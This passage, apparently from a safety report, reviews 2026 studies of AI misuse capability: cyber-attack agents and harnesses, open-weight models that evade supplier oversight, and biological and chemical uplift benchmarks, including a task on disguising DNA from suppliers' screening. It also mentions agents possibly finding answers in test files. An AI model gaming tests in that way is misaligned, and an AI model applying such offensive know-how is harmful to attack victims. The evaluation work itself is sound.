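The cost per run, calculated from the other two columns, shows that equal caps did not lead to equal spending. The independent agents cost about three times as much as the single agent because they are three copies of it. Each copy works alone and tests its own list of suspected flaws, and the system keeps the best result. The 13-point gain therefore comes from repeating the task and checking the answers, without cooperation between the agents.

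In the broader comparison by Kim and colleagues, independent agents did worst, but that design combined their outputs without checking them. In security work, tests can provide that check. The central planner scored low in this security study because its system tests only the first suspicion on its list, whereas the single agent goes down its list until a test succeeds. A planner that could try its second and third ideas might do much better.

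The three models differed far less than the five designs did, with success rates between 47.5% and 52.0%. That fits the earlier finding that the harness matters more than the model when the models are about equally good. When the gap between models is larger, the model matters more. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran the same simple agent with two OpenAI models on 30 web-security challenges in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*. The agent solved nine with GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5.

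These were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent proves it has broken into a practice system by returning hidden text. Bouchari and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 agent an evaluator, which judged each action before the agent took it, and a planner, which explored the system and set out an approach. Each version of the agent had three attempts at every challenge.

| Design, all with GPT-5 | Solved at least once | Solved all three times | Successful runs (of 90) | Average cost | Average time |
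|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 19 | 12 | 45 | $0.90 | 5.6 minutes |
| With evaluator | 19 | 14 | 50 | $0.64 | 13.3 minutes |
| With planner and evaluator | 19 | 16 | 53 | $0.59 | 15.4 minutes |

The added parts made the agent cheaper to run and apparently more dependable, but did not increase the number of different challenges it solved. Without a plan, the agent tended to pursue plausible ideas that led nowhere, while the version with a planner stopped hopeless attempts sooner. Eight more successes in 90 runs could still be partly luck. If the gain in dependability is real, it matters more against targets where the first failure would get an attacker noticed. An attacker who can retry freely needs only one success, which the plain agent already provides.

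Claude Code also solved 19 of the 30 challenges, which Bouchari and colleagues take as a sign that general-purpose agents are a strong baseline. It had one attempt per challenge, and the purpose-built designs averaged between 15 and 18 on a single attempt, so Claude Code was slightly ahead, at a higher cost of $1.26 per challenge. But it ran on a different model, Claude Opus 4.5, so this test can't show whether the lead came from the harness or the model. The result matters for misuse because an ordinary product for programmers, not specially designed for security work, did about as well as systems that specialists had built for it.

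In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim for combining harnesses. All but one of them work at Alias Robotics, and they were testing the company's own model and two of its own harnesses. They gave the model 33 capture-the-flag challenges in each of four harnesses, with the same time limit for each challenge. It solved 15 in Claude Code, 15 in Codex, and ten and seven in the company's two harnesses. When all four harnesses worked at once and could share notes in a common file, the system solved 19.

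The systems used different amounts of computing. The combined system cost $5,480, Claude Code $5,122 and Codex $1,713. The paper accurately describes the combination as 27% better than Claude Code at a comparable cost, but Codex solved as many challenges as Claude Code for a third of the money and finished sooner than the combination. The combination solved four more challenges than Codex alone, at an added cost of about $940 each. The company could have run Codex three times for the price of the combined run, but it ran each harness only once, so there is no way to know how many challenges three runs would have solved. In a separate test with three attempts per challenge and different limits, the same model solved 16.

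There is also little evidence that the shared notes helped. Without them, the four harnesses running side by side solved 17 challenges. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list five challenges that the system gained with the notes, but credit three of them to a harness that neither read the notes nor added to them. Those three gains were most likely due to chance. The count is also doubtful, since five gains and one loss would bring 17 to 21, not the reported 19. An appendix gives another set of results, in which one harness solves 19 challenges alone and the four together solve 29. These may be left over from earlier runs, before the company tightened its precautions against agents finding the answers in the test files.

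The harness still mattered a good deal in this study. The same model solved between 7 and 15 challenges, depending on which harness it used. Part of that difference came from budget. The weakest harness stops after $10 or 100 turns, and it spent $727 in total, less than half as much as Codex.

### Models that no supplier can withdraw

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers avoids a supplier's monitoring and account closures, so the capability of these models matters greatly for misuse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two of them with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on cyber ranges. AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

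Kimi K3, released in July 2026, fits that estimate. It averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, close to the 16 managed by Claude Opus 4.6, which was then five months old. It also completed one run, but the best closed models remained far ahead, with six and seven completions out of ten. In a separate test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 never reached full control, the most serious level, while the best closed models reached it in 20 of 41 cases on average. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in their tests.

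GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers in September 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one of similar ability would arrive between January and April 2027. This extrapolation could easily be wrong. AISI says that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which came before Astra's.

Open-weight models are also cheap to run. At list prices, a 100-million-token range run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model got less far. An attacker with access to many weakly defended networks would not need a high success rate. At Kimi K3's rate of one in ten, an attacker who tried 50 such networks would succeed on about five. As described earlier, Google's analysts consider the cost of premium models one of the main barriers for attackers,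 and each improvement in open-weight models lowers that barrier.

AISI can't tell whether an open-weight model that stops making progress on a cyber range lacks the security knowledge for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan through. A better harness might fix the planning problem but would do little to make up for missing knowledge. AISI thinks its results slightly understate what these models can do, because it made no special effort to tune its setup to them, which a determined user would have good reason to do.

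### Attacks outside the laboratory

These tests don't measure how often criminals or governments use such systems successfully. An attacker must also get into the network and avoid detection. One who uses a commercial model must get past the supplier's safeguards too. The NCSC expects AI to change attackers' methods more than their goals. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it judges that AI is "highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency" of their operations.

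There are signs that this has started. The agency received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The article also describes a major attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Britain's benefits ministry, as AI-fuelled.

The sudden rise doesn't measure what AI added, though it is hard to dismiss. ITPro gives no absolute numbers, so the rise may start from a low base. Victims may also have become quicker to recognise or report AI's part in an attack. And "AI-assisted" could cover anything from a model that polished an email to an agent that ran a whole intrusion. In the same month, Google described an attacker's system of the second kind, which found and exploited flaws without human direction. The cases in Anthropic's September report fall between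 the two, because people chose the targets and agents did part of the work.

Attackers may not need an agent as strong as Astra against most victims. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, helped with 337 and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to its annual report. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Security specialists told ITPro that AI mainly makes it quicker and cheaper to find organisations with old weaknesses. If they are right, the first large effect of cyber agents will be more attacks on poorly protected organisations, and the price of running either of the two best models will matter more than the difference between them.

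### Defenders' use of the same systems

The study by David and Gervais gives a rough measure of how much defenders gain from access to their own source code. Averaged over all designs, the systems confirmed 67.0% of the flaws when they could read the code and 32.7% when they could only probe the running program. Going from one agent to three independent ones added 20 points without the code but only about 7 points with it, and the true gain with the code may be zero. An owner could therefore get most of the benefit from one inexpensive agent, while an outsider would have more reason to pay for three.

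The advantage is smaller for open-source software because attackers can read its code too. David and Gervais also used very small programs. A company's code may be millions of lines long, and an agent could spend most of its budget finding the relevant part.

Over two weeks, AISI staff used several advanced models defensively, to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of AISI's own cloud platform. AISI reports that they found and fixed several real problems. The result is encouraging, but the exercise had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many of those problems the same people would have found in the same time without AI. Using a copy also let the agents explore without any risk to the live service, whereas attackers rarely have a copy to practise on.

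The delay before open-weight models catch up gives defenders some time. For those months, the strongest systems are available mainly through companies that can restrict who uses them and for what, so organisations can search their own networks for flaws first, but this helps only if they then fix what they find. Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, take offline any systems they can't update or monitor, and make sure they can isolate and restore whatever an attacker reaches. As he acknowledges, this advice isn't new, and many of the organisations most at risk have gone years without following it. An agent can shorten the search for a flaw from weeks to hours, but in many organisations someone must still approve the repair, test it and interrupt a working service to install it.

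## Biological and chemical misuse: language models that operate specialist tools

Biology and chemistry differ from cyber work because software can predict whether a design will work, but only a laboratory can confirm it. Most tests of AI systems cover the work done on a computer, which the systems do well. The best test with people doing laboratory work found no clear benefit from AI, but it was too small to rule out a large benefit.

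### Who does what

The computer stage often uses *biological design tools*, specialised models that predict or generate biological sequences or structures. For example, AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists use such tools to develop vaccines, antibiotics and enzymes. More than 1,100 biological tools have been released since 2019, according to a count cited in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND.

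To use most of these tools, a person has to know which one suits the problem, put the data into the right format, run the program and judge whether the result makes sense. A language model in a harness can do much of this for the user. It supplies general knowledge and writes the code, while the specialist tool makes predictions that a language model can't make reliably by itself.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) distinguishes two risks of language models that operate biological tools. These models could lower the barrier to entry by letting people with less training use existing tools, which requires no advance in biology. They could also raise the ceiling of harm by helping experts design something they could not have designed before. The two risks need different tests, because a novice's best alternative is probably a search engine, while an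 expert already has specialist software and colleagues to ask.

Lee and colleagues at RAND tested seven models on choosing tools and on running them. When the question named a function, such as designing a protein, many of the models picked a suitable tool about 80% of the time. All seven did worse when they had to infer the function from a research scenario. Refusals don't explain the drop, because it also occurred in models that answered nearly every question.

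Agents were less reliable at running the tools. They could operate both tools in the study, but most could not do so every time, and their success depended on the protein. Many failures came from mishandling data or from mistakes in working unattended, which a better harness might prevent. Adding biological detail to the request didn't consistently help, so expert users may have less of an advantage than expected, at least when the agent's problems are with files and commands.

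### Eight steps in sequence

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, with nine tasks based on redesigning a protein from a virus that infects people. The researchers withheld the name of the virus, the property they wanted to change and the scoring method. The model plans the work in one task and carries it out on a computer in the other eight, from looking up published data to ranking the finished designs.

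ABLE tested 15 models on each task, ten times per model. Seven models refused every task: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and four of Anthropic's Claude models. The results therefore can't show how capable those seven are, and they include some of the strongest models tested. Of the other eight, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did best.

Gemini 3 Pro earned full marks in all ten runs on four of the eight execution tasks, which involved finding and preparing data and choosing tools. It did so in only three runs on each of the two tasks that relied most on biological judgement. It succeeded five times at running the design tool and six times at ranking the results. Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying the success rates to estimate how often a model would complete the whole sequence, as in the formula for a chain:

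1.0⁴ × 0.3² × 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7%

Each task gives the agent any correct answers it needs from earlier tasks. This doesn't necessarily inflate the estimate, because a run that gets everything right would also reach each step with correct answers. But it spares the agent from keeping track of a long history, and from following a wrong idea for hours before noticing. Cai and colleagues also divided up the work and installed the tools in advance. An agent without that help would probably succeed less often.

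Other features of the estimate could make it too low. It treats the steps as independent, but a run that passes one difficult step may be more likely to pass the next. If every run that passed the hardest step also passed all the others, the success rate would be 30%. The estimate also counts only full marks as success. Human experts averaged 0.70 out of 1 on the ranking task but earned full marks only 30% of the time, so an imperfect answer may still be useful.

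Ten runs per task are also very few. If Gemini 3 Pro's true success rate on a judgement task were 15%, it would have about an 18% chance of succeeding in at least three of ten runs. If the true rate were 50%, it would have about a 17% chance of succeeding in three or fewer. The table shows how much the estimate depends on these rates and on retries.

| Assumption | Estimated success on all eight steps |
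|---|---|
| Rates as measured | 2.7% |
| True rate of 15% on both judgement tasks | 0.7% |
| True rate of 50% on both judgement tasks | 7.5% |
| One retry when the design tool fails | about 4% |
| One retry on every step, with a perfect check | 16% |
| Ten complete attempts, with a way to recognise success | 24% |

The last two rows are optimistic. An agent can see that a program has crashed and run it again, as in the fourth row, but it has no similar signal when its biological judgement is wrong, and it may repeat the mistake. Recognising the one good design among ten attempts could require laboratory work on all ten.

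Using the best model that did not refuse for each step would also raise the estimate, to 6.8%. Jones and colleagues found a similar benefit from pairing models, but picking the best models in hindsight from ten runs exaggerates the gain here.

Eleven human experts attempted three of the nine tasks. They averaged 0.86 at running the design tool, the same as Claude Sonnet 4 and above Gemini 3 Pro's 0.76. The two models did better at ranking designs, scoring 0.90 and 0.92 against the experts' 0.70, and at planning, where both scored 0.88 and the experts 0.55. The planning scores rewarded completeness, and the experts had only an hour to write a plan, while a model can produce a long, thorough list much faster.

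The open-weight models generally did worse, partly because they stopped some runs early. Kimi K2 averaged 0.48 at running the design tool, and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.29. When Cai and colleagues excluded those runs, the averages rose to 0.96 and 0.97, above the experts' score. Excluding failures raises almost any average, so these figures overstate the performance users would get. Still, they suggest that the harness accounted for much of the weakness.

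### How much the specialist tools add

ABLE tests whether models can use specialist tools, but not how much the tools improve the results. *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure that improvement. It tested 15 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 30 scenarios in which the aim was to make a protein more harmful by changing one amino acid. The models proposed changes, consulted up to six biological tools and revised their proposals.

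Nobody made the proteins. Laboratories had already measured the effects of 187,695 such changes for other purposes, and Wang and colleagues looked up each proposal in those results, which they hid from the models. For a change with measured effect R, the score is

z = (R − μ) / σ

where μ is the average effect of all the changes in the same experiment and σ is their standard deviation. A score of 0 is average, and a higher score means more harmful. Each model submitted three proposals per request, and the benchmark weighted them by the model's stated confidence.

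| Condition | Average score, refusals left out | Average score, refusals counted as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, without tools | 0.359 | 0.249 |
| Up to four rounds, without tools | 0.371 | 0.284 |
| One round with tools | 0.407 | 0.275 |
| Up to four rounds with tools | 0.475 | 0.317 |

Before the models used any tools, 21.4% of their first proposals were among the most harmful tenth of measured changes, compared with the 10% expected from random choice. With tools and several rounds, the share rose to 23.5%. The average score rose by 0.116 standard deviations, which would move a typical proposal from about the 64th percentile to the 68th if the measurements followed a normal distribution. So most of what the benchmark detects comes from the language model, and the tools and extra rounds add a modest amount.

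Wang and colleagues cannot say how much of that amount comes from the tools. The agents that used tools also had more chances to reconsider, which can itself improve an answer. To separate the two effects, the study included a control in which models revised their proposals for up to four rounds without tools. Their scores rose by only 0.012 on average, which at first suggests that the tools accounted for nearly all of the gain.

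But the change varied widely between models. One model's score fell by 1.19 in the control and another's rose by 0.61. The standard deviation across the 15 models was 0.38, which gives an approximate 95% interval of −0.20 to +0.22 for the average change. The gain of 0.116 falls inside that interval, so extra rounds alone could explain all of it or none. With refusals counted as 0, revising without tools raised the average by 0.035, about half the gain with tools. Wang and colleagues accept that the control is too noisy to settle the question.

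The paper describes two further experiments that would help but were not run. One would give the agents tool results that belong to different proposals. If scores still rose, the content of the results could not be the cause. The other would let an ordinary search program use the same tools without a language model. The models cited specific tool results in about three quarters of their revisions, which is some evidence that they used the results but does not show that they benefited from them.

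One model also has too much influence on the average. Claude Fable 5 had the largest gain, 0.47, but it refused 87 of its 90 requests, so that figure is based on only three answers. The average gives it the same weight as the gain of a model that answered all 90. Without Claude Fable 5, the average gain falls from 0.116 to about 0.09.

Tools can also mislead an agent when they measure the wrong thing. In one scenario, one tool's scores were strongly negatively correlated with the laboratory results. Seven of the 11 models that answered still improved, but GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored about 0.2 lower. A trained biologist might have known to ignore that tool, so an agent may still need an expert user to get the most from its tools.

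DRYLAB-Bench scores one change at a time in a laboratory test of one property, which is much narrower than testing the ability to make a dangerous organism. A change that improves that property may damage another. The laboratory results were also public, so some models may have trained on them.

### From the computer to the bench

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier SecureBio benchmark, comes closer to laboratory work. It gave agents three tasks: designing pieces of DNA that would join into a longer sequence, disguising a sequence from DNA suppliers' screening, and writing instructions for a robot that moves small amounts of liquid. The study compared eight models with biologists who had a PhD or similar experience and at least two years of programming.

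| Task | Average expert score | Range of model averages |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 0.33 | 0.70–1.00 |
| Disguising a sequence | 0.22 | 0.39–0.78 |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 0.20 | 0.51–1.00 |

The range for the second task covers only four models. Three of the others refused every attempt, and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. The four models in the range did worse on this task than on the first, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the lack of a published method to follow.

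The experts' averages are surprisingly low, but Liu and colleagues give good reasons to think the test underrated them. The experts had to solve each problem by writing code, although biologists normally design DNA pieces with a dedicated program or by hand. Several lost marks for programming errors. The experts also received no feedback between tasks.

The experts' scores also varied widely, which the averages don't show. Kimi K2.5 averaged 0.75 on the first task, more than twice the experts' average, but ranked at the 58th percentile among them, so about five of the 12 experts did at least as well. On this task, Kimi K2.5 could greatly help someone who knows the biology but can't program, though a skilled specialist would gain little from it.

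Liu and colleagues then tried the robot task with real equipment. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, wrote the instructions for joining pieces of harmless DNA from a commercial kit. A person told the model where the materials were, ran its program and sent back any error messages. All three attempts produced the correct DNA.

The model did better in the real laboratory than in simulation. In simulation, it could check its program but often didn't do so thoroughly. In the laboratory, a person made sure it saw every error until the program ran. A coding harness could do this automatically.

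The robot did only part of the laboratory work. People bought the kit, set out the materials, supplied the starting concentrations and carried out the later steps that confirmed the result. The procedure is standard, and three successes are too few to estimate its success rate reliably, since a method that works 60% of the time would succeed three times in a row about 22% of the time.

### Novices in a laboratory

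The largest public trial of novices in a laboratory found no clear benefit from language models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy research.

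The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the control group's 6.6% rate, that interval corresponds to a success rate with language models of about 1.6% to 17%. The trial therefore can't rule out that models greatly reduce novices' success rate, or that they more than double it.

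Hong and colleagues had designed the trial assuming much higher completion rates, 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the control group's actual rate, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The experts they consulted had underestimated how hard the tasks would be for novices.

People with language models made more partial progress. They completed the cell-culture task 68.8% of the time, against 55.3% for people without them, and finished it about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. The researchers then pooled all the tasks and estimated that language models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but the researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

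Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Both of the laboratory trial's intervals end at 2.62, just below the start of this one. The comparison is rough because Zhang measured accuracy on problems, while the laboratory trial measured completion of a long practical sequence. But it fits the idea that language models help much more with knowledge and analysis than with manual skill.

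The participants' accounts support this explanation. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show how to handle cells or equipment. People with language models came to think less of the models during the trial, while people without them increasingly thought the models would have helped. In Zhang's study, language models working alone often beat novices who were using them, so some of the novices' difficulty was in getting good answers from the models.

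Specialist tools might fix some of those problems. When participants asked for help joining DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The participants had to write their own questions to the chatbots. In ABC-Bench, agents that could run code and check their work did well on a related design task. Hong and colleagues say their results should not be used as an estimate for systems with added tools or for the worst case with the best models.

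Participants also used old models. They began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. Newer models would probably give fewer wrong sequences, but it is less clear how much they would help someone whose cell cultures keep dying.

In other ways, the trial made the work easier than it would be for a harmful actor. The laboratory was already built and stocked, and the participants never had to buy anything, hide what they were doing or join the tasks into one continuous project. Even so, only nine of the 153 completed the central tasks. This is a real case of the limiting physical step in the earlier example, because most novices would still fail at the laboratory work even with perfect computer help.

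That limit matters less for people with laboratory skills, who may therefore gain more than novices from an agent that runs design software. ABLE weakly supports this. The experts with only the minimum qualifications averaged 0.72 at running the design tool, compared with 0.94 for those with hands-on experience and 0.86 for Claude Sonnet 4. But the first group had only four people, and they were still specialists. A trial that gave working biologists their usual tools, with and without an agent, would measure this better than another trial with novices.

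### Chemistry

There is little evidence on chemical misuse. ABLE, DRYLAB-Bench, ABC-Bench, the RAND study and the novice trial all concern biology. The best-known chemical results are older demonstrations by specialists, which show that a system can do a task but not how much it would help someone without the skill.

The most famous experiment in this area, described in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022), used a small American drug company's software and no language model. The software normally proposed new molecules and rejected those it predicted to be toxic. When the researchers made toxicity the goal, it proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including known nerve agents and many unfamiliar compounds that it predicted would be more toxic than those agents.

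The researchers made none of the molecules. The toxicity predictions may have been wrong, and some of the compounds may have been unstable or impossible to make. The known nerve agents provided little uplift because their structures were already public. The experiment also required people who understood the software. It showed that a specialist tool could be easy to redirect, but it did not show whether a non-specialist could use it.

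In 2023, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, by Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, described Coscientist, a system that connected GPT-4 to web search, technical manuals, a programming environment and laboratory equipment. Coscientist planned and ran standard reactions, although people still had to move samples between machines.

ChemCrow, from Bran, Cox and colleagues, gave GPT-4 access to 18 chemistry tools. Working with an automated laboratory, it planned and carried out the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts. Chemists preferred ChemCrow's answers to those of GPT-4 without the tools, especially on harder tasks, but when GPT-4 acted as the judge, it tended to prefer the answers produced without them. This disagreement is a reason for caution in using language models to grade chemical work, since a fluent answer can contain mistakes that only a chemist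 would notice.

Both systems worked with ordinary substances and well-understood reactions, and the people running them were chemists with access to costly equipment. Neither study compared novices with and without the system. The studies are good evidence that tools can extend what a language model does in chemistry, but they offer only weak support for misuse uplift.

More recent testing has focused on knowledge. ChemBench, which Mirza, Alampara and colleagues published in 2025, has more than 2,700 questions, and the best models outscored the best human chemists on average. The models still failed some basic questions and were often confident when wrong. Inferring laboratory success from those scores would repeat the mistake that the novice trial exposed in biology. A chemical version of ABLE that tested the same model with and without its tools would be more informative, and a trial with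 harmless substances would be better still.

Physical limits matter in chemistry too, but they differ from those in biology. Because pathogens reproduce, a small amount may be enough to start an outbreak, whereas a large chemical attack needs a correspondingly large amount of the chemical. An attacker must obtain materials that many governments control, handle them without being poisoned, keep the product stable and find a way to spread it. A language model can give advice about some of these problems but can't supply the materials or the equipment.

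Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, shows how demanding the physical work can be. It had plenty of money, trained chemists and its own production plant, yet it struggled to produce the nerve agent at scale and used an impure batch in the attack, which still killed 13 people. In a 2011 study for the Center for a New American Security, Danzig and colleagues concluded from the cult's programmes that chemical weapons were probably easier for such groups to acquire than biological ones. If so, the difficulty of the physical work may protect less well against chemical misuse than against biological misuse, though a single cult from before the internet age is weak evidence for either.

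### What developers' thresholds mean

AI developers have to decide how to protect a model before anyone can run a trial like Hong's. Several have therefore set capability thresholds, and they apply stronger protections when a model might give serious help with chemical or biological weapons. The first major decisions of this kind came in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and run code, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI also called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

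These decisions reflect the limits of the evidence, but they are easy to misread as measurements of uplift. A developer that cannot rule out uplift can reasonably act before knowing how large the effect is. The tests behind such decisions provide more evidence about biology than about chemistry, even where one threshold covers both. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI have both used ABC-Bench, whose three tasks all involve DNA.

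The novice trial also included Claude Opus 4, which participants used without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Anthropic had thought this model risky enough for stricter protections, yet the trial found no clear increase in completed work. This doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong, because the trial could easily have missed a doubling of success, and it gave participants a chatbot rather than an agent with specialist tools. It also tested only novices, so it provides little evidence about people with laboratory experience.

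## Testing and safeguarding a whole system

The score from a test of a dangerous ability belongs to one combination of parts:

s = S(M, H, T, B)

Here M is the model, H the harness, T the set of tools and B the budget. The same model could score higher with a different harness or a larger budget. To judge misuse risk, a tester would like to know the highest score that a harmful actor could reach:

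C(M) = max S(M, H, T, B), over every H, T and B the actor can obtain

A single test gives only a lower bound on C(M). Testers can raise that bound by trying better harnesses and larger budgets, but they can't try everything, and some of the harnesses people will use with the model don't exist yet.

### What a larger budget reveals

The compute budget is the easiest part of a system to vary. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks and added existing results from two cyber benchmarks. All the models ran in one simple harness, which summarised the history when it grew long. A model could submit an answer and then refine it or try something else, up to 999 times. In half the runs, the model saw each answer's score.

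The table compares the budget that published tests usually allow with the largest budget in the study. The last column, calculated from the others, is the gain divided by the number of times the budget doubled.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
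| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (bug repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench's gain looks small mainly because its usual budget was already close to the maximum. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Bug repair had nearly levelled off by 16 million tokens, and HealthBench scores barely changed. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems, so each was worth about eight points.

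All ten models were still improving on 71 short cyber tasks when they reached the 50-million-token limit, which fits AISI's earlier results.

The most likely explanation for these differences is that extra budget helps when an agent can find out that its current answer is wrong, as a coding agent can by running its program. HealthBench has no built-in way for a model to find out that its medical advice was poor. In every HealthBench run without feedback, the model ended up submitting essentially the same answer repeatedly.

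Two benchmarks fit this explanation less well. Humanity's Last Exam gave the models no tools for checking their work, yet it had one of the largest gains. Feedback accounts for part of that, since the average gain was 15.5 points with it and 8.3 without. Generous scoring may account for more, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model couldn't identify which one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models could run tests but gained little, perhaps because the usual budget already allowed most of the useful checking. McFadyen and colleagues call the explanation plausible. A proper test would remove the means of checking from a task and leave everything else the same.

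*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar split within security work. Agents solved more of Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, when they could spend more, but extra spending did not meaningfully improve their results on BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark. If that pattern holds more widely, attackers will gain more than defenders as computing gets cheaper, but one benchmark on each side is weak evidence.

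How a tester divides the budget also matters. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the chance of at least one success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten attempts, presumably because each attempt was too short. A careful test therefore needs both long runs and sets of shorter ones.

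Testing with a small token budget can also understate progress between generations of models. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models can usually complete cyber tasks that would take a person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, that rises to about 14 hours. Among models released over the previous year, the upward trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. This is partly because longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. On AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens that any agent needed rose roughly as the human working time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

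AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which a larger budget no longer lets a model complete new tasks. Finding that point takes time, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* points out that thorough tests are getting longer and more expensive while frequent releases leave less time for them. Methods for testing agents are also immature. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government AI safety bodies, reports a joint exercise that focused more on problems of method than on scores.

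### When the harness improves after the test

A thorough assessment can go out of date without any change to the model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out this argument in detail. They studied what they called post-training enhancements, which include tools, prompting methods, harnesses, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data. To compare them, they calculated a *compute-equivalent gain*:

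CEG = C′ / C

An enhancement's gain is C′/C, where C is the computing used to train the original model and C′ is the amount a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score. Toolformer, for example, was a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On some tests of facts and arithmetic it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so its gain was at least 20. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computing as the original training. Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above five.

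These ratios are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors had reason to choose benchmarks that made their results look good. A huge ratio can also mean only that extra training hardly helps on a particular test. One of their estimates for a mathematics benchmark was 1.2 million, and they themselves doubted such figures. But their argument depends only on the weaker claim that many people can improve a finished model cheaply, which has proved true since 2023.

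They concluded that testers should use the best enhancements available and treat the result as a lower bound. Developers should also leave a *safety buffer* by applying protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. Suppose a developer regards a 50% success rate on some task as dangerous and expects later harnesses to triple the odds of success. A 50% success rate means odds of one to one, and a third of that is one to three, so protections should start at a 25% success rate. However, it is hard to know whether to expect a tripling or something much larger.

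Developers' frameworks have allowed for later improvements in different ways. In 2025 Anthropic assessed whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". This covered ordinary improvements but left surprising ones for later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on repeated assessment. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, commits the company to a risk report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models, including older ones. Anthropic also promises extra analysis between reports, but the triggers are events involving new models, such as the release of a significantly more capable one. If someone published a much better harness for an old model just after a report, the next scheduled assessment could be six months away.

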